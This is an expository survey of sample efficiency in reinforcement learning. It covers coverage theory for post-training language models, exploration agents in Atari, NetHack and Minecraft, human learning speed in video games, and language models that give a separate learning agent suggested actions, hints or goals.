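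The paper's own algorithm, *SpannerSampling*, avoids this problem by filtering answers from the base model. It first draws many pairs of answers and compares their features. It uses a reward check only when a pair differs in a way that earlier checks have not covered. The number of such pairs depends on d and the required precision, not on how many answers the algorithm draws, so it can keep drawing until rare good answers turn up.

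It then alternates between estimating rewards from the features and searching for answers with high estimates. To find one, it samples answers from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. It ignores estimates for answers unlike any it has checked, because an error there could make it search for answers the base model almost never writes.

In SpannerSampling, the number of attempts is proportional to C, but the number of reward checks does not depend on it. The algorithm leaves the base model unchanged, so after training it still finds every answer by the same filtering, which takes about C draws each time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is roughly nine draws per answer for the 80% solver and 7,500 for the solver with the confident mistake.

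The trade is worthwhile when checking an answer by expert judgement or a laboratory test costs far more than generating one, but not for maths problems with an automatic checker.

### Exploring one step at a time

The coverage coefficient of a long answer can be very large even if every step is easy. For a single right answer, *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it as the product, over all tokens, of one divided by the probability of the right token. For the 80% solver, each factor is 1.25, so the product is 9.3 after ten steps and about 7,500 after forty.

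Foster and colleagues show that if a learner explores step by step, the amount of exploration it needs can scale with the largest factor rather than the product. The largest factor can be 2 or less in a task where the product is at least 2^H. Their step-by-step version of SpannerSampling has to restart from partial answers, which is easy with text because a language model can continue from any of them. It learns which last steps lead to reward, uses that to evaluate the steps before them, and works back to the start. It needs only outcome rewards, and a "step" can be a whole lemma in a proof.

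The bound requires a stronger assumption, that the features at each step are enough to express the best policy for that step. This does not follow from the features being enough to predict the reward of a complete answer. The bound also depends much more steeply on the other quantities in the problem, and Foster and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Exploring step by step helps much more when a task is long than when the model is confidently wrong. The largest factor is 1.25 in the forty-step puzzle but 1,000 in the ten-step puzzle, where one option has a probability of 0.1%.

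### Why next-token training produces coverage

Nobody designs a base model to have a low coverage coefficient. Pretraining only teaches it to predict text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this tends to produce good coverage anyway. They replace the coefficient, which a single hopeless question can make enormous, with the *coverage profile*:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N ]

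Here π is some reference distribution, such as the one that produced the training text. The profile is the probability that an answer drawn from π is at least N times less likely under the model than under π. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile for a good policy equals, up to constant factors, the shortfall of *best-of-N*, which draws N answers and keeps the best. Suppose the training text answers a type of question correctly 10% of the time, and the model's probabilities are too low by a factor of 100 or more on 1% of that text. The best of about 1,000 attempts then falls short by at most about ten percentage points.

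The explanation depends on the logarithm in the training loss. If a model gives a passage N times less probability than the true distribution of the text does, its loss on that passage is log N higher than the true distribution's, or 6.9 higher for N = 1,000. A model with a poor coverage profile does this often, so with enough text the penalties add up. Lower loss on other passages cannot make up for them, because a model can have lower loss than the true distribution on a sample only by fitting chance patterns, and the proof limits how much it can gain that way. The model with the lowest loss therefore cannot have a poor coverage profile.

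The loss can be a poor measure of coverage. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 5,000 and the training data contain 1,000 examples. There is an 82% chance that the event is absent from the data, in which case the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss on new data is then infinite, even though it fails to cover only 0.02% of cases.

Length causes a similar problem. Even for a model with one adjustable weight, the gap between the model's loss on whole sequences and the lowest possible loss can grow in proportion to sequence length. If we used that gap to predict the number of attempts needed, the prediction would grow exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues bound coverage directly, and their bound barely depends on length for models with few adjustable weights. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the gap grew with length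 but the coverage profile did not.

This conflicts with the puzzle less than it seems to. In the puzzle, the solver's errors at each step are independent. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the model uses the same weights at every step, so enough data can correct most steps together and leave a small share of questions badly covered. For models with a very large number of weights, their bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the text before them. Most tokens are easy to predict, but if every token were hard, the amount of training data needed would again grow with length.

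Developers may therefore be choosing their starting points badly. In the graph-reasoning task, further training kept lowering the loss but sometimes made coverage worse, and the coverage profile predicted success over many attempts better than the loss did. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing saved versions of a model by counting how often one version gives a passage at least N times the probability that another does.

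Their argument assumes that the training text covers the task. If the text contains no good solutions, or almost none, even a model that matches it perfectly will have poor coverage.

### The barrier for outcome rewards

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out what coverage implies for policy-gradient training. In their setting each question has exactly one right answer, a sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. If the base model gives the right answer probability α, a version of policy gradient can reduce the failure rate to ε with about

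(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, leaving out logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the features separate the right token from the wrong ones.

For a whole set of questions, the amount of sampling needed depends on the *likelihood quantile*. If the questions are ranked by the probability that the base model gives to the right answer, the likelihood quantile at ε is the probability below which the lowest share ε of them falls. When each question has one right answer, the likelihood quantile contains the same information as the coverage profile, because the profile gives the share of questions below a given probability and the quantile is its inverse.

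Suppose the base model assigns the right answer at least 1% probability on 95% of questions and almost none on the other 5%. Reducing the failure rate to 6% takes on the order of 100/γ² checks. Getting it below 5% can take on the order of k^N/γ² checks, as many as a blind search through every possible answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove matching lower bounds, so in the worst case no other method with the same base model and outcome rewards could do much better.

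More efficient pretraining cannot remove the barrier in the worst case. Theoretical work shows that, after any pretraining method, the model may give the right answer with a probability of only k^(−N) on a share of questions about as large as its existing failure rate. Training with outcome rewards then gains almost nothing. Real models are often in a better position because they already solve many problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can make those successes reliable.

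A small artificial task illustrates the barrier, with 128 tokens per answer, 32 possible tokens and 32 clusters of questions. On four clusters, the base model gave the right answer a probability below 10^-12. After 4,000 updates on 1,024 questions each, training with outcome rewards had made no progress on any of the four. The result mostly confirms what those probabilities predict, since about 130,000 questions per cluster is far too few to expect even one success. The clusters are also orthogonal in the model's input, which limits how much success on one can help with another, whereas real maths problems overlap more.

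Their test on real models is weaker evidence. They drew 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen3-8B, a model trained for reasoning, and from its base model. The trained model did better at most difficulty levels, but both scored zero on the hardest problems. A model with a 1% pass rate would also score zero in 64 attempts about half the time, so 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. The test also compared two finished models, so it could not show how performance on individual problems changed during training.

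### What process rewards change

The exponential barrier disappears if a checker can test after every token whether the answer is still correct. The learner can then keep the tokens accepted so far and redraw the next one until the checker accepts it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that this reduces the worst-case number of checks from about k^N/γ² to about Nk/γ², ignoring logarithms and the 1/ε term. For the sizes in their artificial task, k^N is about 10^192 and Nk is 4,096. In the experiment, process rewards raised the probability of a correct answer on the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed.

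The method draws half of the new tokens from the base model and half at random, so that it can still find the right token when the base model is confidently wrong. The table illustrates this with the puzzle, giving the average number of picks needed to find the right sequence, including all picks in failed attempts.

| Solver | Steps | Feedback only at the end | Feedback after every pick |
|---|---|---|---|
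| Blind | 10 | 10.5 million | 40 |
| 80% at every step | 10 | 93 | 12.5 |
| 80% at every step | 40 | 300,000 | 50 |
| 80% at nine steps, 0.1% at one | 10 | 74,500 | 1,011 |
| The same, with half of all picks blind | 10 | 26,000 | 25 |

With feedback after every pick, the long horizon does almost no harm, but the solver that starts with a confident mistake does far worse than one that starts with no knowledge. Mixing in uniformly random picks removes most of that disadvantage. This takes few extra samples because the puzzle has only four options per step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding one badly underrated token this way could take about 200,000 draws.

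Other theorists have found that outcome rewards are less of a handicap than this suggests. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the data already cover good answers, learning from outcome rewards is no harder than learning from process rewards, apart from factors polynomial in the horizon. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reply that the barrier they identify is computational. Even if a learner could work out an accurate reward function from such data, finding answers that score well could still take exponentially many queries.

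Process rewards, which score each step, can also reduce the data needed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the learner knows the rules and the reward depends on d features. Any learner needs a number of attempts exponential in d with outcome rewards, but about d²/ε² attempts are enough with a reward for each step. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcome rewards when one fixed mixture of situations and actions can represent what every policy does. That condition is hard to meet if a model may write any text and each different text counts as a new situation.

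All of this assumes an accurate checker of partial answers. If a problem has many valid solutions, the checker would also have to recognise every partial answer that could lead to one.

### What the proofs assume

The algorithms of Foster and colleagues and of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu apply to models in which training changes only the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of fixed features. In practice, reinforcement learning can also change the features, so a model might learn to represent an unsolved problem as similar to one it can solve. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that deep networks train roughly like the simplified version after pretraining, but they call the extension to realistic models perhaps the most important question they leave open.

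The proofs also assume that the target is *realizable*, meaning that some setting of the weights produces the best policy or, for pretraining, matches the distribution of the text. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's margin condition is a strong version of this assumption because it requires one set of weights to score the right next token above the others for every question.

The case of a single correct answer per question matters most for reasoning tasks. A model might give each of ten thousand valid derivations a probability of one in a million and still answer correctly 1% of the time. *The Coverage Principle* defines a version of the profile based only on the final answer, which can be much more favourable than the version for complete texts.

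That work proves that best-of-N requires coverage, but it does not establish how little coverage is enough for reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) addresses that question more directly, with experiments that raise or lower the base model's probability of a target answer before reinforcement learning begins.

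## Agents trained from scratch on games, and how people compare

The proofs about locks describe worst cases. Researchers have used video games to measure how many steps real agents need on long tasks. They can count every step in a simulator and start an agent with random weights, so that it knows nothing about keys, ladders or monsters.

For games that run in real time, the counts can be converted into hours. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so a common training budget of 200 million frames is about 926 hours of play. Atari agents usually choose one action for every four frames. In Minecraft, agents act 20 times a second.

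### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps, and can go a long time without scoring. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) gives a human reference score of 4,753 points. MuZero, a strong agent that plans with a learned model, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

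The usual remedy is an *exploration bonus* for reaching unfamiliar situations. Counting visits, as UCB-VI does, fails when almost every screen differs from the last in some detail. Random network distillation (RND, 2018) estimates familiarity instead. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's predictions are worse on screens unlike those it has trained on, so its error can serve as the bonus. RND scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge.

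Randomness can make a bonus like this unreliable, because a screen of static can keep looking new no matter how long the agent watches it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its bonus on learning progress, which static does not produce. An agent with this bonus started to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps (at least 93 hours of play), while RND took 50 million (at least 231 hours).

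Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that the main waste comes from training a policy to pursue the bonus, since the bonus keeps changing while the policy learns. Their method, GowU, explores without training a policy. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy repeats one randomly chosen action for 5 to 15 steps, with occasional random changes. The program then ranks the surviving copies in each group by score and breaks ties with the RND error. Copies that have lost a life restart from a saved snapshot of the top-ranked copy. If a whole group has died, its copies restart from earlier snapshots.

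After 400 million frames, or about 1,850 hours of play, the routes GowU had found averaged 98,249 points. Exploration failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from the ranking. A memorised route can't be replayed reliably, because in this version of the game the console replaces a quarter of the player's choices with the previous action. In a second phase, PPO therefore trains a network from starting points near the end of a route and moves the start earlier as the network improves. The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points, the best score so far for an agent without specific knowledge of the game. Go-Explore, an earlier method that also returned to saved positions, had reached 43,791. The human record is 1,219,200.

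The 1,850 hours are only part of the total experience, since the second phase used far more frames than the first. The method also requires saving and restoring the game's state at will, which is impossible with a physical robot.

### Forty billion steps of NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieves an object and escapes. Human wins take 10,000 to 100,000 turns. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with the game's wiki. As of April 2026, only humans had won.

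The strongest from-scratch agent so far, from *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), trained for 40 billion steps. It earned reward for revealing new parts of the map. The game's own score is a poor guide, because a player can raise it indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak enemies. A controller sets the weights of five rewards for the next 1 to 128 steps, and a lower-level policy acts to earn the weighted total. The five are the map reward and rewards for going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience.

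A plain PPO agent seemed to learn to always go down. It entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top of the dungeon, in fewer than half its games. The two-layer agent regularly visited both the Mines and the Oracle, a landmark between levels 5 and 9, and found the way into a third area about twice as often as the next-best agent. This is a clear advance, but all these places lie in roughly the first ten levels.

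The agent with the extra layer overtook simpler ones only after about 5 billion steps. The layer did not seem to help with long-term planning, since changing how much weight the controller gave to distant rewards made little difference. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from better exploration.

The agent started with random weights, but its designers already knew that food and armour matter and that it sometimes helps to climb back up. They built some of that knowledge into the five rewards. Other researchers have used language models to supply such rewards.

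Such long runs are practical because each simulated step takes little compute. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), a NetHack run of 30 billion steps took about 14 days on one graphics processor, or roughly 25,000 steps a second.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, so an agent can practise on predicted events as well as real ones. DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, compresses each screen into a code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will end. Two more networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, then train on imagined sequences of 15 steps. In Minecraft, the agent trains on each real step about 32 times and imagines a sequence each time, or roughly 480 imagined steps for every real one.

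The world model avoids the limit of one bit per attempt because it learns from every screen, with or without a reward. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks by preventing either the screens or the rewards from shaping the model's codes. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the screens.

The best-known result is DreamerV3 collecting diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a player to gather materials and craft a series of tools in a randomly generated world. An attempt lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent earned one point for each of 12 milestones, up to and including the diamond, so it received far more guidance than it would in a combination lock problem. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while agents using three standard algorithms found none. At the end of training, DreamerV3 collected a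 diamond in only 0.4% of attempts.

Reports differ on how long this took. Scientific American (2025) reported about nine days of continuous play, which matches the computing time on one graphics processor with 64 copies of the game running at once. Hafner and colleagues put the game time at about 100 days, but at 20 steps a second, 100 million steps come to 58 days. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but they have already learned the game, so their time is not comparable to the agent's learning time.

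A later agent, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play, without playing the game during training. Its result is therefore evidence about the value of human data, not about learning from scratch.

Crafter is a simpler, two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, with 22 achievements to unlock. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) trained a world-model agent on Craftax-classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. The agent earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after one million steps, equivalent to about 15 achievements per attempt. The last few achievements take many more steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) used a PPO agent without a world model, which received the game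 state as symbols instead of pictures. After 10 billion steps, it unlocked almost every achievement in each attempt, but collected a diamond in only 35% of attempts.

DreamerV3's world model has to redraw the whole screen, including details that don't matter for the game. Newer designs change what the model has to predict: MuDreamer predicts which action led from one situation to the next, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts the model's own internal representations instead of redrawing the screen.

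Agents do not always need an explicit world model to solve puzzles that require planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push, because boxes cannot be pulled. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that agents without a model solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps, while an agent that simulated moves with a learned model solved 90%. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced DRC, a network with memory and no explicit model. DRC solved 99% of the test levels after the same number of steps, according to the comparison in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). These were small levels with four boxes, and the agents earned a point for each box they placed on a target.

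The next table converts the step counts into playing time. NetHack, Sokoban and Crafter advance only when the player acts, so their times assume one action a second, which is slow for a practised player.

| Game | Agent | Training steps | Playing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | GowU, exploration only | 400 million frames | 1,850 hours | 98,249 points |
| Minecraft | DreamerV3 | 100 million | 1,390 hours | Diamond in 0.4% of attempts |
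| Crafter | World model of Dedieu and colleagues | 1 million | 278 hours | 69.66% of maximum reward |
| Crafter | PPO | 10 billion | 317 years | Diamond in 35% of attempts |
| Sokoban | DRC | 1 billion | 32 years | 99% of levels solved |
| NetHack | Two-layer agent of Matthews and colleagues | 40 billion | 1,270 years | Early landmarks, no win |

Agents have come closest to human learning speed on Atari 100K, a test that allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *From Observations to Events* (2026) equates 100,000 actions to two hours of human play. In 2023, Hafner and colleagues named EfficientZero the leader. It searches ahead with a learned model, but it also benefited from resetting levels early to see more varied situations. The technology news site The Decoder reported that BBF, an agent without a world model, beat the human testers on average with the same two hours of practice.

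The 26 games in that average do not include Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest. After 200 million frames, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on that game, less than half the human reference. On Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, it scored 0, while GowU's policies reached 101,972, close to the human record of 114,000. A world model helps an agent learn more from what it has seen, but DreamerV3 has only a mild push towards random actions to help it find new situations. Exploration methods address that second problem.

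### How quickly people learn Atari games

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played before, and told them only which keys to use. People were known to outperform DDQN, a leading agent of the time, in Frostbite and Venture, while DDQN was better in Amidar and Stargunner.

People played better than chance within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they matched an experienced human tester in three of the four games. In all four, they took only a few minutes to pass the score DDQN reached after 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours.

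The curves slightly overstate human performance because they plot each player's best score so far, which can never fall. The comparison also uses an outdated agent, DDQN, which needed hundreds of hours for the kind of games that agents now learn in two. But people's 15 minutes is still only an eighth of that time, and practice time hasn't improved similarly on the harder exploration games.

### Hiding what people know

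Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, and takes a key to a door. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of prior knowledge at a time, keeping the layout, rules and shortest solution the same. In a few other versions, they changed the controls or physics instead. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

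| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 | |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn as misleading ones, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
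| Empty space disguised, and all platforms and ladders drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The version with plain blocks shows how much players relied on recognizing objects. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because nothing on the screen indicated the order. The decoy blocks hurt performance even more, because players could no longer rely on the guess that anything standing out from the background was worth visiting.

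People took 6.1 minutes with misleading pictures and 4.3 minutes with blank ones. Their mistake was similar to the confident one in the ten-step puzzle. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden elsewhere by chance.

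The 20-minute average for the fully masked game may be too low. Many players gave up, and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep people playing. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

### How the agent responded

To check whether the masks had simply made the game harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested four of them on a learning agent with a curiosity bonus. They used a smaller game because the one people had played was too large for agents of the time. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the look of platforms and ladders made no significant difference to the agent. Only drawing every platform and ladder differently slowed it down, to nearly twice as many steps. This is probably because the agent's network processes the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears, so it has a built-in assumption that things that look alike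 behave alike.

The results support the claim that the masks removed knowledge, with two reservations. The agent's figures are averages over five successful runs and leave out any that failed. A cluttered screen could also tire or confuse people without affecting a network, so the agent is an imperfect check on visual difficulty.

In a pilot version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, or just under a minute, and about 6,500 with the cues redrawn. The agent took about 4 million in both cases, which is roughly 22 hours at the human pace. Hiding the cues cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The fully masked version of the large game slowed people by a factor of 11. If the same factor applied to the small game, people would still be over a hundred times faster than the agent.

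Visual knowledge accounts for a large part of human speed, but far from all of it. Some of the rest may come from knowledge that the masks did not remove, since even in the fully masked game things still fell down and the left arrow still moved the player left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard to finish themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. People may also be better at learning from each attempt, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of the remaining knowledge.

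Tsividis and colleagues found no such effect when they blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite. First-game scores averaged 417 with the blur and 356 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two results are compatible, because knowledge about objects saves time only when the objects in the game behave as that knowledge predicts. Seeing a key can lead a player to try it on a door, but nothing about real birds would lead a player to expect that the birds in Frostbite push people around. The blur also left the igloos and ice floes recognisable.

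### What practice time leaves out

Counting only the minutes spent on a new game ignores everything a person learned before it. A 20-year-old awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, over a hundred times what DDQN got from 200 million frames. Most of that time had nothing to do with video games, and nobody knows how to convert it into an equivalent amount of game practice. Some of what people know may not come from experience at all. Dubey and colleagues point to research showing that infants have a basic notion of objects at two months, and that the ability to quickly recognise individual objects develops at around 18 to 24 months.

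The agents also differ from people in vision, memory and learning rules, and DDQN had to learn to process images while it learned to play. Comparing a person with an agent therefore involves many differences at once. Comparing groups of people isolates the effect of the cues much better, because the groups differ only by chance, apart from the cues the researchers chose to remove.

People can also learn about a game without playing it. Tsividis and colleagues had one group read Frostbite's instruction manual before starting and showed another group a recording, less than a minute and a half long, of a good game. The readers averaged 1,848 points in their first game and the viewers 1,144, compared with 356 for people who had neither. The viewers may have copied what they saw, but the readers had to work out how to play from a written description. None of the agents trained from scratch could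 have used the manual.

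## Experiments in which a language model advises a separate learning agent

Language models have usually trained on many game manuals, wikis and walkthroughs, which an agent that starts with random weights cannot use. Researchers have therefore paired a small network that learns by reinforcement with a separate language model that gives it suggested actions, hints, goals or rewards. Because the small network can also learn alone, they can train it with and without the language model and compare how many steps each version needs.

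How many samples a language model's advice saves depends heavily on how good the agent is without it. The savings are largest in comparisons with simple learners such as Q-learning and PPO, and much smaller in comparisons with agents that plan or explore well.

### A shortlist of actions

Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used a language model to narrow the choice of actions in text games. One of them, ALFWorld, sets household tasks such as putting a cellphone on an armchair. An attempt lasts up to 60 steps, with up to 50 possible actions at each step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only for finishing the task.

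At each step, their method shows the situation to Qwen-1.5 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and samples five replies. A simple rule matches each reply to an action in the game. A small network trained by Q-learning then estimates the value of each suggested action, and usually picks one with a high estimate. The language model itself never changes. With a very large number of replies instead of five, the policy would be

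π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to action a in situation s, Q is the learned estimate, and α sets how closely the policy follows the language model. This policy maximises Q minus α times the KL divergence from the language model, which is the same trade-off as in the theory of coverage.

The agent can choose only from actions that the language model suggests in its five replies. An action with a probability of 25% appears in at least one of the five replies 76% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.1% appears only 0.5% of the time. This shortlist saves attempts by removing useless actions, but it can also remove the only useful one.

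After training on 28 ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved 62% of them, compared with 19% for the language model alone. On 26 new tasks, the figures were 38% and 4%. Plain Q-learning over the full list of actions struggled to start learning. Lengthening the shortlist from five replies to ten at test time raised success on the training tasks to 77%, which suggests that the five had often left out the right action. With fifteen replies, success fell to 65%, probably because the Q-network had never learned to estimate the value of the extra actions.

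Yan and colleagues also report a reduction of more than 90% in the samples needed, in a different test where agents learned from recorded steps of the cooking game Overcooked without playing it. The agent had to serve a salad. It earned 0.2 for each ingredient it chopped and 1 for the finished dish, minus a tiny penalty per step. The standard method was CQL, a form of Q-learning that lowers its estimates for actions the recordings don't contain. The table gives average rewards.

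| Recorded steps | CQL | CQL with shortlist | Imitating the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,186 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 3,892 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 7,571 | 0.32 | not tested | 0.78 |
| 11,939 | 0.32 | not tested | 0.53 |
| 23,869 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

With up to 12,000 recorded steps, plain CQL learned to chop the vegetables but not to serve the salad. With the shortlist, about 1,200 steps were enough to serve it most of the time. The shortlist therefore reduced the data needed to reach a reward of about 1, but plain CQL had caught up by 24,000 steps, and the table does not show how many steps the shortlist version needed to reach 1.3. CQL is also a weak baseline for small datasets, since imitating the recordings did better on every set except the largest. The sets also differed in quality, with good examples making up between 30% and 57% of the steps.

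### Steering a search

In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a stronger agent, UniZero, which learns a world model from scratch and uses it to plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move, the search simulates a few dozen continuations, spends more of them on moves that look promising, and then favours the move it tried most.

PriorZero is UniZero plus a language model with three billion weights. The language model first describes the situation without recommending anything, then gives a probability to each legal action. The search starts from the average of these probabilities and the world model's own:

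P(a) = ½ π_world(a) + ½ π_LLM(a)

The language model influences only the first move of each imagined continuation, because the world model represents later positions only as numbers, with no text for the language model to read.

In the text adventure Detective, for example, the agent had twice walked north into an empty closet and come back. The world model still assigned a 59% probability to going north and 24% to going west, where the rest of the house was. The language model assigned 95% to west. Averaging the two raised the probability of west to about 60%, and the search broke out of the loop.

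Averaging is safer than a shortlist because, if the language model gives the right action no probability, averaging only halves that action's starting probability in the search. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's algorithm has a similar safeguard against a confident mistake because it draws half its tokens at random.

Xiong and colleagues tested PriorZero on four games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures. The longest was Zork I, with up to 500 steps per attempt and about 55 actions to choose from. PriorZero reached high scores much sooner than UniZero in two games and finished with a higher score in Zork I. In Detective, UniZero led early and PriorZero overtook it later.

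The language model had to keep learning for the advantage to last. When the researchers froze it, its suggestions helped early in Zork I, but the score then levelled off, and the frozen version did poorly even in Detective. The full method therefore retrains the language model at intervals, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the world model had expected. Starting this retraining immediately, while the world model's estimates were still mostly noise, ruined performance in Zork I. The researchers ran each failed variant only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

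Both agents also trained on 18 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions and randomly generated rooms. They learned at similar rates at first, and their final average scores were 0.82 for PriorZero and 0.79 for UniZero, out of a maximum of 1. On a level called SynthLoc, whose instructions use phrases such as "to the left of", UniZero scored 0 and PriorZero 0.96. That level adds 0.05 to the difference between the averages, which is more than the whole gap. The language model helped greatly on SynthLoc, where the agent had to understand the instruction, but made little difference to the average on the other levels.

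Both groups also tried other uses for a language model. Yan and colleagues used Qwen-1.5 7B to turn the game's text into numbers for the Q-network, which worked better than a small text encoder but worse than the shortlist. Xiong and colleagues tried four alternatives in Detective: using a language model to choose the moves, to choose them after reinforcement learning, to predict what would happen next, and to encode the text. The text encoder did best of the four but finished below PriorZero. In these experiments, language models helped most by identifying plausible actions.

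### Hints in the observation

An agent that receives hints from a language model is free to ignore them. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025), the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 suggests an action every five steps, based on a map of a BabyAI room drawn in text characters, the instruction, and the agent's last five actions. A PPO agent receives the suggestion as an extra input, along with a flag that marks whether a hint is present, and learns from the usual reward how much to rely on the hints.

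| Task | Measure | PPO alone | PPO with hints | PPO with perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the only object | Frames to reach 50% success | 1.08 million | 120,000 | |
| Go to a named door | Final success | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | Final success | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The often-quoted ninefold reduction in frames comes from the easiest task, which both agents eventually solved every time. On the door task, the hints reduced the number of frames needed by a factor of only 1.2. On the hardest task, PPO alone never reached 25% success in five million frames, so no exact speed-up can be calculated.

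The gain on the hardest task may come partly from extra information. The language model saw the instruction saying which object to pick up, but the basic PPO agent did not. When the researchers gave the instruction to both agents, success was 15.9% without hints and 20.4% with them, a gain of 4.5 percentage points instead of 12.3. PPO may have been slow to learn what the words meant, in which case the hints worked partly by translating the instruction.

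The hints were often wrong. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of them by hand and found that 73% matched the best action, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The errors did not visibly hurt performance, since the agent with hints ended up performing at least as well as the plain agent on every task. But even with perfect hints from a planning program, the agent failed more than half the time on the hardest task, so better hints alone would not have solved that task.

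The same task was one of the easier ones in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, and UniZero trailed PriorZero on it by at most 13 points. Their agents could choose an action such as "go to red ball 1", and the software worked out the route, whereas PPO had to turn and step forward one square at a time. Shortening the task this way seems to have helped at least as much as the language model's hints did.

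### Goals to try

A language model can also suggest goals and leave the agent to learn how to reach them. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one such method, ELLM, and tested it in the game Crafter. Codex, a language model for writing code, suggested the goals, and the agent earned a reward for reaching them. ELLM had no access to the game's list of 22 achievements, yet its agent learned to unlock about six per attempt. An agent whose rewards were based on the real list unlocked nine. About 5% of the suggested goals were impossible in the game.

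ELLM queries a language model for new goals throughout training. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by having the language model write a program that takes the state of the game and returns several goals with weights. The program can run at every step without another query. The language model also lists which actions serve each goal, and the agent stores these lists for reuse.

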